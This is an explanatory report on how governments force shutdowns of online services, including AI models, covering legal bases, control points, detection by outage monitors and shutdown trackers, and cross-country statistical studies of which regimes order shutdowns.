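# Government Capacity to Force the Shutdown of Domestic Online Services, Including AI

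## What a forced shutdown is and what a government needs to carry one out

A forced shutdown is a government order or act that makes an online service unavailable against its operator's wishes. The service may be a mobile network, a messaging app, a cryptocurrency exchange or, since 2026, an AI model. Governments justify shutdowns by citing public safety, national security, disinformation, exam cheating or harm to children. The effects range from a few hours without mobile data in one town to the permanent closure of a business. A government can attempt many shutdowns and still be mediocre at carrying them out, so the number of attempts is not a reliable measure of its capacity.

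### Three forms

Sources define "shutdown" differently. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), applies the term to any deliberate government disruption that keeps large numbers of people from communicating online, whether the government cuts the connection or only blocks a messaging app. The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, treats the blocking of particular sites separately. The distinction is useful here because cutting a connection and blocking an app require different tools and leave different services running.

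A network shutdown cuts or slows internet access itself for a region or a whole country. During the 2011 uprising, Egypt's authorities turned off the internet for nearly a week to disrupt protesters' communications. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to cut access, which is to withdraw the routing announcements that networks elsewhere use to find addresses in the country. Slowing access can have nearly the same effect. OHCHR notes that when a government limits phones to 2G, people are nominally online but practically cut off.

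Service blocking stops users in a country from reaching a service that keeps running. In March 2022 Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator, announced blocks on Facebook and Twitter and, ten days later, on Instagram (Feldstein 2022, *Government Internet Shutdowns Are Changing. How Should Citizens and Democracies Respond?*). The platforms kept running in other countries. Users can often get around such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country.

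In a closure at source, the government makes the operator, its host or its power supplier stop the service itself. Customers can't use a VPN to get around this, because the service is no longer running. Open Net Association's *Internet shutdown and social media platform blocking in Indo-Pacific*, a survey of national laws, cites a report by Reporters Without Borders that Iran had shut at least twelve internet providers for failing to install adequate filters. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's AI models also went to the company rather than to the networks that carry them.

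### What makes a service domestic

A state can shut down a service at its source only if it can reach something the service depends on. A service is domestic to the extent that its operator, staff, servers, payments or users are within the state's reach.

A government's legal claims tend to extend further than its power to enforce them. According to the UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer, the act covers a foreign company's service if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or is accessible in the UK and carries a material risk of significant harm to people there. *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes how enforcement depends on where the company's assets are. If the company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to confirm the fine as a debt and then send bailiffs. If it has none,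 Ofcom has to find people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. This can be difficult because some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers require little information.

Ofcom says that neither it nor the UK courts can use the Act's powers to disrupt a business to shut down a website globally. In July 2026 it announced that a suicide forum outside the UK had blocked British visitors, and that this was the most the Act could achieve. A country that has only a service's users within its borders can block the service, but to close it, the country needs control over the servers, the money or the people who run it.

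### From legal basis to appeal

A shutdown order starts from a legal basis, or a claim to one. Open Net Association surveyed 55 countries, using legal sources from about 2017 to 2019, and found that the most common basis was state power over internet providers. In 21 countries, the state either owns the main providers or can act against them over a licence condition or regulatory violation. Mobile carriers need exclusive radio frequencies and wired carriers need access to public ducts and poles, so both depend on state permission and owe cooperation in return. A provider that refuses to block a single page can in principle lose its licence, and with it the whole network. Another 18 countries relied on broad grounds such as national security or public order. Nine relied only on narrow grounds such as war or terrorism, and eight, including Sweden, the United States and Thailand, had no legal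 basis for network shutdowns.

The lack of a statute offers little protection against a shutdown, though. OHCHR reports that governments often give no legal basis for shutdowns, and that in 138 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021 observers could not identify which authority gave the order.

Where the issuing body is known, it is usually the telecommunications regulator, acting without a judge. In Open Net Association's survey, only Montenegro and El Salvador required court approval for every shutdown, while Kazakhstan and Jordan required it for some. Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, ministers can press for action but cannot issue the order. In January 2026, when users of X were making sexualised images of people with its AI tool Grok, the government could only urge the regulator, Ofcom, to consider an effective ban, as Eastern Eye's *UK government urges Ofcom to consider banning X over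 unlawful AI images* reported. To obtain an order, Ofcom has to apply to a court, name the service and the firms the order should bind, and supply evidence of a continuing failure to comply with the law. The court must find the order proportionate to the risk of harm and weigh the rights of the provider, of the firms it would bind and of the service's British users. The order must state a compliance date and an expiry date or period.

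The government next needs a control point, meaning a firm or facility through which the order can take effect, and then compliance. Governments secure much of that compliance through licences and fear. Companies have told the UN human rights office of threats against their employees and infrastructure if they refused. Services can also comply before any order is issued, and a list of court orders would miss these cases. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* describes seven sites that blocked British visitors after contact with the regulator's supervision staff, without a formal investigation.

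Someone then has to check that the service is down. Hall and colleagues cite reports that Russian telecoms firms must route all traffic through state-run monitoring points, which lets officials check directly. A regulator without such equipment depends on tests, complaints and the firms' own reports.

Appeal is the last stage and often comes too late to stop a shutdown. In Open Net Association's survey, only Germany and South Africa gave providers an internal appeal. Most other countries leave them to sue in the ordinary courts, usually after the shutdown has begun, so a three-day blackout will normally be over before a judge considers it. Operators with money can bring legal challenges at earlier stages, with mixed results. Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's demands for content moderation data in the High Court and lost, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge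 against British watchdog*.

### Control points

The choice of control point largely settles which form a shutdown takes and how much of the service survives it.

| Control point | What it can stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Network operators | All traffic in an area, or traffic to chosen services | The service abroad, and access through VPNs if the network is up |
| App stores | New downloads and updates | Installed copies and the web version |
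| Hosts and cloud providers | The servers, and so the service for everyone | Copies with another host |
| Banks and payment firms | Subscriptions, deposits and payouts | Free use, and payment by other routes |
| Power companies | A data centre at a known site | Sites with their own generators or another supplier |
| Staff | Whatever needs their work, passwords or signatures | Automated systems and colleagues abroad |

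Governments often turn to network operators because, as Hall and colleagues point out, internet providers are easy to list and usually fall under the state's jurisdiction. But operators have limited ability to block a service precisely. Feldstein judges that blocking by numerical address works poorly because a service can change its address. Interfering with the domain name system, the directory that turns names into addresses, doesn't stop users who choose a different directory server. Crude blocking can also affect users in other countries. When Pakistan's government asked for a block on YouTube in 2008, Pakistan Telecom altered its routing, the false route spread to other networks, and for many hours YouTube traffic from all over the world went to Pakistan.

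A government can stop a service more cleanly by acting against its host. Hall and colleagues observe that every server has a physical location, so police can seize a machine inside the country, and if the service runs in a rented cloud, the state can order the hosting company to cut it off. Registries, which keep the official lists of domain names, can transfer a name to someone else, making the site hard to find without touching the server.

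An order under section 144 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* goes to firms that support or promote a service, such as payment companies, search engines and advertising networks. *Access denied*, a critical reading of the bill by the digital-rights campaign group Open Rights Group, argued that such orders could also reach hosts like Amazon Web Services. Section 146 lets the court turn to internet providers and app stores only if section 144 orders have failed to prevent significant harm, or probably would fail, and even then the order should leave other services alone as far as possible. Regulators who work through telecoms licences start with the internet providers.

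### Attempt, compliance and persistence

A lasting shutdown requires the government to decide on it, the operator or an intermediary to obey, and the service to stay down. The probabilities multiply:

P(lasting shutdown) = P(attempt) × P(compliance given attempt) × P(persistence given compliance)

An attempt is the government's decision to order a shutdown. Compliance means that the operator or intermediary does what the order requires. Persistence means that the service stays down, does not move to another country or provider, and is not replaced by a substitute. The government's capacity is the chance that an attempt leads to both compliance and persistence, which is the probability of compliance multiplied by the probability that the shutdown then persists.

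Two invented countries each have 1,000 occasions on which the government might want to shut down a service. Country A attempts a shutdown on 30% of them, operators comply 90% of the time, and half of those shutdowns last, which gives 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.135, or 135 lasting shutdowns. Country B attempts a shutdown on only 2% of occasions, operators comply 95% of the time, and 80% of those shutdowns last, which gives 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.015, or about 15 lasting shutdowns.

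B has the greater capacity, at 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 compared with A's 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. A would still rank far higher by number of lasting shutdowns, with about nine times as many. If B's government became as willing as A's and nothing else changed, it would force 228 lasting shutdowns to A's 135.

A count of shutdowns, such as the 133 incidents that the Internet Society recorded for 2024, reflects both governments' willingness to shut services down and their ability to do it. OHCHR warns that a state with thorough control of its networks can censor systematically without ever resorting to a temporary shutdown, and would therefore look harmless in such a count.

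The formula has two complications. First, persistence has to be measured over a set period, and the sensible choice is the period for which the government wanted the service down. Hall and colleagues describe network disconnection as rarely a long-term solution, because the government loses the benefits of the internet along with everyone else, and a government that restores access after a week as planned has not failed. Second, governments presumably prefer targets that they expect to give in, so the compliance rate among past attempts may overstate their capacity, and it is weak evidence about a kind of service that they have never tried to close. A country like B also provides few attempts to learn from, only 20 in 1,000 occasions.

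### How researchers score countries

Explaining why countries differ on these terms requires national measures, and three sets of scores recur.

The liberal democracy index comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Country specialists, typically five or more per question, rate things like whether the executive obeys the courts, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how harsh and reliable the raters are. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines electoral democracy with legal and institutional limits on power. The product of the two gets half the weight, so good elections cannot fully make up for powerless courts. The electoral part already includes government censorship of the media, so part of any correlation between the index and shutdowns results from how the index is built.

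The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. Their compilers combine existing surveys of households and firms with ratings by risk analysts, charities and public bodies, giving more weight to sources that agree. Scores traditionally run from about −2.5 to 2.5, with a published margin of error. Government effectiveness is a common stand-in for state capacity, a state's general ability to carry out its decisions through its administration, courts and police. It measures perceptions of public services and the civil service, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a hosting company would promptly obey a shutdown order.

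Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, derived his cultural dimensions from questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries answered in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The dimensions include power distance (how far people accept an unequal spread of power), individualism, and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguous situations). Later researchers added others from different surveys. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100 and describe national averages, not individuals. IBM's staff were not a representative sample of their countries' populations, and the questions were about their work, not about which online services a government should be allowed to shut down.

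## How shutdowns are detected and counted

Researchers need a record of shutdowns to compare with countries' scores, but few governments publish one. Existing records differ widely. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital-rights group Access Now, lists 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. In early 2026, the Internet Society's online tracker showed 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025. Most of the difference comes from how each organisation finds shutdowns and what it counts as one.

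### Verified reports

Access Now coordinates KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 366 organisations in 106 countries. Its staff collect first-hand accounts, news articles, government orders and traffic measurements, and list a shutdown once they can attribute it to a deliberate act by a particular actor. Some informants work inside governments and telecoms companies and speak on condition of anonymity.

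Access Now counts "shutdown instances", which it defines as a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions with the same circumstances, justification, method and perpetrator. Each instance should correspond roughly to one decision by someone in authority. If a government plans in advance to cut the internet on every morning of an exam period, that counts as one instance, while several snap decisions to cut it during a protest count separately. A platform block that runs for years counts as one instance per calendar year.

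This method can detect a blackout in a single neighbourhood, and it is the only method here that routinely records who gave the order and why. But it depends on witnesses. Access Now believes the list omits hundreds of local shutdowns by Myanmar's junta, partly because the junta has cracked down on the activists who would verify them.

Besides government orders, the definition also covers airstrikes on telecoms equipment, cyberattacks, and fuel embargoes that leave networks without power. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 18 of the 2025 shutdowns to perpetrators outside the affected country. A study using the list to examine what governments can order at home would need to exclude these cases.

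### Network signals

The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project (IODA), at Georgia Tech, detects lost connections without needing a witness. Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues (2023), in *Destination Unreachable*, describe the three signals that it monitors for each country:

- **Routing data.** Every five minutes IODA counts how many blocks of 256 addresses appear in the routing announcements that reach at least half of its main observation points. This number is normally very stable, so the system raises an alert when it drops below 99% of the median for the previous 24 hours.
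- **Active probing.** IODA sends short messages, or pings, to about 4.2 million address blocks at least once every ten minutes and works out from the replies which blocks are online. The alert threshold is 80% of the median for the previous seven days.
- **Background traffic.** A "network telescope" records stray traffic arriving at unused addresses, much of it from infected or misconfigured machines. When a country loses its connection, its machines stop sending this traffic. The signal is noisy, so the threshold is only 25% of the seven-day median.

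Staff then check the alerts by hand. They record an outage if two signals show a prolonged drop at the same time, or if one does and an outside source confirms it. They also look at unrelated countries, because a simultaneous worldwide drop probably means IODA's own equipment has failed. In Sudan on 30 June 2022, the routing and probing signals fell together at 05:30 UTC, and the media reported a government-ordered shutdown during protests.

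IODA is much weaker on mobile networks because they put many phones behind a few public addresses. This matters most for India, which accounted for 85% of the local full-network shutdowns on Access Now's list when Bischof and colleagues examined it. Of those Indian shutdowns, 72% affected only mobile networks. *Durbin* (2024), a paper proposing an alternative detection system, points out that probes also cannot reach devices behind firewalls and that some network owners find them intrusive, complain and block them.

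The alternative is to watch the traffic that users already generate. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for millions of customers, can do this because it exchanges traffic with thousands of internet providers. When Sudan cut access for school exams in June 2022, Cloudflare's data showed national traffic falling between 08:00 and 11:00 on each exam day, according to the Internet Society's tracker. But a fall in traffic isn't enough to identify the cause. Cloudflare's *Q2 2023 Internet disruption summary* (2023) lists severe weather, damaged cables, power cuts and cyberattacks alongside government shutdowns.

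### Tests on users' devices

A block on one messaging app may barely change a country's total traffic. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) looks for such blocks through volunteers who install its app, which tests whether their connection can reach particular websites and services.

The results can also show how a block works and which providers are applying it. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), written with the Venezuelan group Conexion Segura y Libre, draws on OONI tests from Russia, where each provider carries out the state's blocking orders itself and the results vary between networks. In Myanmar, most anomalies pointed to blocked IP addresses, but some providers had tampered with DNS instead. This detail is more useful for studying compliance than a single national figure.

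OONI can detect that a service is blocked only if a volunteer on an affected network tests that service during the block. It has little data on platforms with few users in a country, and testing one app is not much use when the whole connection is down.

### Expert ratings

V-Dem, whose democracy index relies on country specialists, also asks specialists how often a government shuts down domestic internet access. It separately asks whether the government has the technical capacity to do so, whether or not it does. The answers come closer than any list of events to separating willingness from ability. But the capacity question is about cutting internet access, not closing a service at its source.

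The ratings are annual and national, so they can't show which day a shutdown began or which province it hit. They also lag behind events. Bischof and colleagues warn that yearly indices may miss sudden changes in a government's behaviour, such as those around a coup.

The specialists presumably read the same news and campaign reports as everyone else, which makes their ratings less independent than they look. The other sources overlap too. Access Now and the Internet Society both use data from IODA, Cloudflare and OONI, and Access Now also uses data from the Internet Society. IODA sends suspected disruptions to partner organisations for validation. When two lists agree about a shutdown, they may both be based on the same measurement.

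### Telling orders from accidents

A cut cable and a government-ordered shutdown can look the same in outage data. Bischof and colleagues combined IODA's outage records with Access Now's list of shutdowns to find out how they differ. They included only national events from January 2018 to August 2021. IODA's staff had recorded 896 of these, with precise start and end times. Access Now had listed 82 national full-network shutdowns, with dates but no times of day.

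The researchers converted IODA's times to local time and matched an outage to an Access Now entry if it began in the same country between the entry's first and last day. In some series of exam-day shutdowns, the first cut fell just before the entry's first day, often because the entry mistakenly gave the date of a news article instead of the date of the event. The researchers therefore extended the window back by 24 hours and checked each new match by hand.

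An IODA event counted as a shutdown if it matched an entry on Access Now's list, or if IODA's staff had already attributed it to a government order or an exam. This gave 182 shutdowns: 133 on both grounds, 19 through matching alone and 30 through IODA's notes alone. The remaining 714 events counted as "spontaneous outages", meaning disruptions that no government ordered. Another 37 shutdowns on Access Now's list matched nothing in IODA's records, bringing the total to 219 in 35 countries. IODA's staff had logged no match for nearly half of Access Now's national shutdowns.

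The events that IODA had timed showed clear differences:

| Pattern | Ordered shutdowns | Spontaneous outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Lasted a multiple of 30 minutes | Over 55% | 15% |
| Lasted exactly 4.5, 5.5, 8 or 10 hours | 45% | Under 1% |
| Median gap between starts in the same country | 1 day | 39 days |
| Began exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 days after the previous one | 67.7% | 0.17% |
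| Began on the hour or half hour | 87.4% | 39.6% |
| Visible drop in all three IODA signals | 94.5% | 55.3% |

When the researchers switched from Universal Time to local time, the share of shutdowns that began exactly on the hour rose from 47.3% to 74.2%, while the distribution of start times for accidental outages hardly changed. Shutdowns were also less likely to begin on a Friday, a day off in parts of several countries that shut down the internet often, including Syria and Iraq. These patterns can help distinguish shutdowns ordered by officials from accidents such as cable failures.

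Political events also helped to distinguish shutdowns from spontaneous outages. A shutdown was about 9 times as likely on a day with a protest as on a day without one, 16 times as likely on an election day and almost 300 times as likely on the day of a coup, although the data contained only seven coups. Spontaneous outages showed no such increase. A country's political system was a less useful indicator, because countries with spontaneous outages also tended to be less democratic than those with no disruptions.

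These patterns are an imperfect test for shutdowns. Myanmar, Syria and Iraq account for 143 of the 182 timed shutdowns, so the exact durations and daily repeats largely reflect exam timetables in Syria and Iraq and nightly cuts in Myanmar. A one-off shutdown that a government orders in a hurry may look quite different. A drop in all three signals is weak evidence by itself because accidents are much more common than shutdowns. At the rates in the table, about 170 shutdowns and 400 accidents would have shown such a drop. The method also relies on reports of shutdowns, so the researchers would have counted an unreported shutdown as an accident.

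The causes of some outages remain in dispute. When Kenya's internet failed during protests in 2024, providers blamed undersea cables, but the Internet Society considers a deliberate shutdown likely. In Cameroon in 2025, the state-owned operator and private providers blamed a fault at a cable landing station, while activists accused the government. The Internet Society treats that case as ambiguous, but Rosson and Anthonio list Cameroon among the countries that imposed shutdowns around protests and elections that year.

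### The latest counts

Access Now's count of shutdowns rose from 289 in 2023 to 304 in 2024 and 313 in 2025. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India 65, together just over half. Pakistan followed with 20, Russia with 19, Iran with 11, Tanzania with 8 and Iraq with 7. The figures for Myanmar and Russia include shutdowns imposed from abroad. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases.

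The Internet Society's report covers 61 countries over seven years. India again has the most shutdowns, more than twice as many as Iraq, which is second. Asia and Africa are the worst-affected regions, and South Asia alone accounts for 48.8% of the shutdowns.

Iraq ranks high mostly because of how shutdowns are counted. The Internet Society's tracker lists each exam day separately, so four days of exam-related internet cuts in Syria in August 2022 appear as four shutdowns. For 2025, the Internet Society counted 59 exam-related shutdowns, while Access Now counted 11.

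| | Access Now | Internet Society | IODA's outage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one entry represents | Roughly one decision | One disruption | One loss of connectivity |
| Cuts on ten exam days under one plan | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A platform block lasting three calendar years | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Which platform blocks qualify | Two-way communication services | National blocks on a country's ten most popular web services | None |

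The two lists also show different trends. The Internet Society's total for 2025, as its tracker stood in early 2026, was well below the 133 shutdowns it recorded for 2024, while Access Now's total rose. The Internet Society's count of exam-related shutdowns rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59. Its count of protest-related shutdowns fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024.

Ranking countries by days under a shutdown produces a different order. China comes first in the Internet Society's data because of a single case, its long-running block on services including Google, Facebook and WhatsApp. By the end of 2025 that case accounted for 2,556 days, the whole period since the tracker's records begin. Access Now has only two entries for China in 2025.

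In the Internet Society's data, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less, and the longest national blackout up to the end of 2025 lasted 102 days. By contrast, service blocks that are still active have lasted a median of more than 900 days. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a shutdown as over when traffic returns to at least 80% of its earlier level, which may not be when the government withdraws its order.

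### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Shutdown totals depend on what counts as one shutdown. According to the Internet Society, the government of the Indian state of West Bengal ordered internet access suspended in seven districts from 11:00 to 15:15 on seven dates in March to prevent exam papers from leaking. This could be counted as one shutdown (one order), seven (one per day), or 49 (one per district per day).

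With two countries, the choice of unit can decide which one appears to be the worse offender. In the records that Bischof and colleagues matched, the same shutdowns appear in both units:

| Country | Access Now entries | Matching IODA disruptions | Disruptions per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 7 | 22 | 3.1 |
| Myanmar | 6 | 53 | 8.8 |

Iraq had more shutdown decisions than Myanmar, seven to six, but Myanmar had more disruptions, 53 to 22. After the 2021 coup, Myanmar's military cut the internet night after night, and Access Now grouped these shutdowns into a single entry. The number of decisions is closer to the number of attempted shutdowns, while the number of disruptions shows how often people lost access and how often operators complied.

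The difference remains large in current data. The six exam-related entries for Iraq in Access Now's 2025 list cover 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more that affected only the Kurdistan region. A statistical model of the number of shutdowns could therefore give quite different results depending on which list the researcher uses.

### What the lists miss

India ranks near the top of every list partly because its shutdowns are easier to document. Courts there have required authorities to publish shutdown orders, which Access Now says partly explains why it can document so many. Indian groups also search hard for cases. *Let The Net Work* (2022) describes how SFLC, a legal services organisation, has tracked shutdowns since 2012 through news reports, public orders, citizens' accounts and freedom-of-information requests.

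Even so, the Indian record is incomplete. Human Rights Watch's *India: Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* found that 11 of the 18 states that had shut down the internet did not publish their orders, although the Supreme Court had directed them to. According to SFLC.in, Rajasthan's home department disclosed 26 unreported shutdowns in reply to an information request. These were missed despite India's published orders, active press and dedicated tracker, so the gaps in more secretive countries are probably much larger.

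Secret pressure on operators makes those gaps harder to fill. MediaNama (2021), an Indian technology publication, notes that information about shutdowns often comes from local internet and telecoms companies, which share it at great risk. Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only about a third of the protest-related shutdowns in Access Now's 2025 data. Operators that are more afraid of their government should be more willing to obey it and less willing to disclose shutdowns, so the countries with the highest compliance may also have the poorest records.

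Network measurements cannot detect some forms of compliance. Lenz, Volpert and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Control*, compared censorship in 20 countries. They write that Vietnam lets Facebook and Google operate while pressing them to remove content. In India, the companies that provide mobile apps typically enforce blocks themselves, so a researcher looking for interference by internet providers may find none. The high-risk websites that blocked British visitors after contact with Ofcom did so without a formal order. This is a serious problem for a study of closure at source, because an operator that quietly withdraws its service to comply looks much like one that withdraws it for commercial reasons.

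Better monitoring makes the growth in shutdowns look larger than it is. IODA can now measure individual provinces, which makes local shutdowns easier to confirm, and Access Now is adding long-running platform blocks that it used to miss. As a result, published totals keep changing. Morning Star's *Last year saw a record number of internet shutdowns by governments* (2025) reported 296 shutdowns for 2024, but the count has since risen to 304. That revision of eight is almost as large as the increase from 304 to 313 in 2025. IODA's data from before 2022 is no longer publicly available, and the Internet Society finds that older shutdowns are more likely to be unconfirmed.

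Shutdown counts leave out orders that fail, and this is their most important omission for measuring government capacity. Access Now requires a disruption of more than an hour, the Internet Society requires a loss of access, and IODA can only record a drop in its signals. If a minister tells an operator to cut the network and the operator refuses, none of the three would record it. The lists therefore include only attempts that worked, at least briefly, so a compliance rate calculated from them would be close to 100% for almost every government.

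## Which institutions predict shutdowns: cross-country statistical studies

Most cross-country studies examine which governments shut down the internet, and very few examine how effectively they do it. The studies consistently find that shutdowns are more common in less democratic countries. Their findings on elections conflict, and the evidence on state-owned networks is weaker than it first appears. The studies rarely cover courts or general state capacity, which should matter a great deal when a service resists an order.

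### The usual model

The standard approach starts with a table that has one row per country per year. One column records whether the country had a shutdown that year (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the others hold its democracy score, income and so on. A logistic regression then estimates how each of these predictors relates to the chance of a shutdown:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a shutdown, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The model uses the logarithm of the odds because it can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Raising e to the power of a predictor's coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

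A reader can learn little from an odds ratio without knowing the starting risk. In a hypothetical country with a 5% risk of a shutdown each year, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. If state ownership of the main network has an odds ratio of 4 (a coefficient of about 1.39), the odds rise to 0.21 and the risk rises to 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17%, which is more than triple the starting risk but less than quadruple. In a country that started at 50%, the same odds ratio would raise the risk to 80%.

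A yes-or-no outcome treats a country with one shutdown the same as Myanmar, which had 95 in Access Now's list for 2025. **Count models** predict the number of shutdowns instead. The simplest, Poisson regression, assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean, which is false when two countries account for half the world's total. Negative binomial regression allows for more variation. Zero-inflated models also allow for two kinds of country with no shutdowns, those that would never order one and those that had no occasion to that year.

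**Rare-event corrections** are used when a sample contains few shutdowns. Ordinary logistic regression then tends to underestimate the chance of a shutdown, and it fails if a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly. For example, if no democracy in the sample had a shutdown, the best-fitting coefficient for democracy is infinite. Penalised methods such as Firth's keep the estimate finite, but they can't supply the information missing from a sample with only ten shutdowns.

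Countries also differ in ways that nobody has measured, such as how a colonial administration laid out the first telephone network. **Fixed effects** give each country its own baseline, so the model compares the country with itself at different times. This removes every stable difference between countries, including some a researcher may want to study. Constitutions and courts rarely change much in four years, so the model largely misses their effects. Fixed effects work much better for studying elections and protests, which vary over time.

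**Selection models** are used when the data leave out some cases for reasons that affect the answer. For example, a government may attempt only the shutdowns it expects to succeed. A selection model estimates one equation for whether the government attempts a shutdown and another for whether the attempt succeeds, and allows unmeasured influences on the two to be related. It works best with a variable that affects the attempt but not the outcome. Selection models would be the natural way to study capacity, but they need records of failed attempts, which the main lists of shutdowns leave out.

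The best-known studies of shutdowns mostly use other methods. Some compare groups of countries without a regression, one uses a form of logic, and another fits a linear model.

### Regime type

*The Dictators’ Digital Dilemma* (Howard, Agarwal and Hussain, 2011), an early attempt to count government interference with the internet, recorded 606 incidents in 99 countries from 1995 to early 2011. Authoritarian governments were responsible for 52% of them, democracies for 39%, emerging democracies for 6% and fragile states for 3%. A preprint of the same research, *When Do States Disconnect Their Digital Networks?* (Howard, Agarwal and Hussain, 2010), has 566 incidents in 101 countries and almost identical shares. The researchers searched news databases, security blogs and other websites for incidents, then classified each country's government using Polity IV, a dataset that rates political regimes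 year by year.

The dataset has no rows for countries and years without an incident, so these percentages don't show how likely a democracy or an autocracy was to interfere. Until about 2002, most of the states that interfered were democracies, perhaps because democracies had more people online. The dataset also counts much more than shutdowns as incidents. It includes blocked websites and arrests, such as those of two people who had tweeted the location of police during the 2009 G20 protests in Pittsburgh.

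Democracies and authoritarian governments differed more clearly in how they interfered. Authoritarian governments cut off all internet access about twice as often as democracies did. Democracies were the most likely to act through internet providers. One of the first incidents was of this kind. In 1995, German prosecutors demanded that CompuServe, an online service provider, block sex-related material. CompuServe could not block it only for its 220,000 German subscribers, so it removed 200 discussion groups for all 4 million subscribers worldwide.

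Bischof and colleagues provide a better comparison because they include years in which nothing happened. They sorted country-years between 2018 and 2021 into three groups and compared their scores on V-Dem's liberal democracy index:

| Country-years with | Number | Median democracy score | Median score for the military's power to remove the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national shutdown | 55 | 0.151 | 0.33 |
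| A national accidental outage | 310 | 0.279 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 514 | 0.465 | 0 |

No country-year with a national shutdown scored above 0.481 for democracy. The shutdown group scored 0.314 below the group with neither shutdowns nor accidental outages. But the group with accidental outages also scored 0.186 below the group with neither, more than half the gap for shutdowns. Autocracies tend to be poorer and to have less resilient networks, so part of the apparent effect of dictatorship on shutdowns may be an effect of whatever makes connections fragile, which a study that looked only at shutdowns would miss.

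Each observation in these medians is one country in one year, so Myanmar is in the "neither" group for 2018 and in the shutdown group for the other years. The 55 shutdown years come from at most 35 countries, so they provide less independent evidence than 55 separate countries would.

The comparison covers only national events, so it also leaves out India's local shutdowns, the most prominent example of frequent shutdowns in a country with competitive elections. Its finding that national blackouts are rare in democracies doesn't extend to local ones.

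### State ownership of networks

Governments usually need internet providers to carry out a shutdown, so state-owned providers ought to make shutdowns easier. *Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) tested this idea on 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Ten of the elections had shutdowns, which the study defined to include slowed connections and blocks on major platforms.

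They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that codes each condition as present or absent and looks for combinations that always go with the outcome. It produces no coefficients or margins of error. The conditions were whether the state held a majority stake in at least one provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether the election was violent. The combinations they found fit every case:

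| Combination | Elections | Elections with a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned provider, autocracy | 6 | 6 |
| State-owned provider, democracy | 14 | 0 |
| No state-owned provider, violent election | 4 | 4 |
| No state-owned provider, no election violence | 9 | 0 |

The method chooses the rule after seeing the data, so a perfect fit in 33 cases is weaker evidence than it seems. State ownership by itself made no difference in these cases. Shutdowns accompanied 6 of the 20 elections in countries with a state-owned provider (30%) and 4 of the 13 in countries without one (31%). Shutdowns were much more closely associated with regime type, accompanying 9 of 11 elections in autocracies and 1 of 22 in democracies. The one democracy with a shutdown was Gabon, which other democracy ratings class as an autocracy.

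Any effect of ownership therefore has to come from within the autocracies. All six elections in autocracies with a state-owned provider had a shutdown, compared with three of the five in autocracies without such a provider. This is suggestive evidence at best, since if the two elections without a shutdown were distributed at random among the eleven, both would be in autocracies without a state-owned provider 18% of the time. The paper also has a data error, since one table lists Djibouti and Ghana among the countries with shutdowns, while another lists Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of Congo instead. The totals are the same in both tables, and the text discusses a shutdown in Congo.

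Freyburg and Garbe coded a country the same way whether the state owned its dominant provider or one small firm among many. They argue that state firms often run the backbone that other providers rely on. Bischof and colleagues used a finer measure, the share of a country's internet addresses that belongs to state-owned providers. Among countries with such providers, this share tended to be higher in years with shutdowns. It was about the same in years with accidental outages as in years with neither. State ownership is thus tied more specifically to deliberate shutdowns than the democracy score, which also predicts accidental outages.

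Bischof and colleagues also argue that autocracy is a much better indicator of a shutdown in countries where the state controls more than half of the addresses. The average democracy score for shutdown years was 0.13 in those countries and 0.22 elsewhere. These averages don't establish the claim, because countries with state-controlled networks may be less democratic in every year, including years without shutdowns.

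Private ownership is not much protection either. All three licensed providers in the Republic of Congo were privately owned when the interior minister told them to shut down during the 2016 election. In Uganda that year, the major providers blocked social media as ordered, but Vodafone Uganda's connections kept working. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that compliance depends on who the owners are. A company based in an established democracy may face condemnation at home for obeying, while a local owner with ties to the president has good reason to obey. In an article for the Open Technology Fund, they argue more generally that a government's ability to cut access depends on its relationship with telecoms companies.

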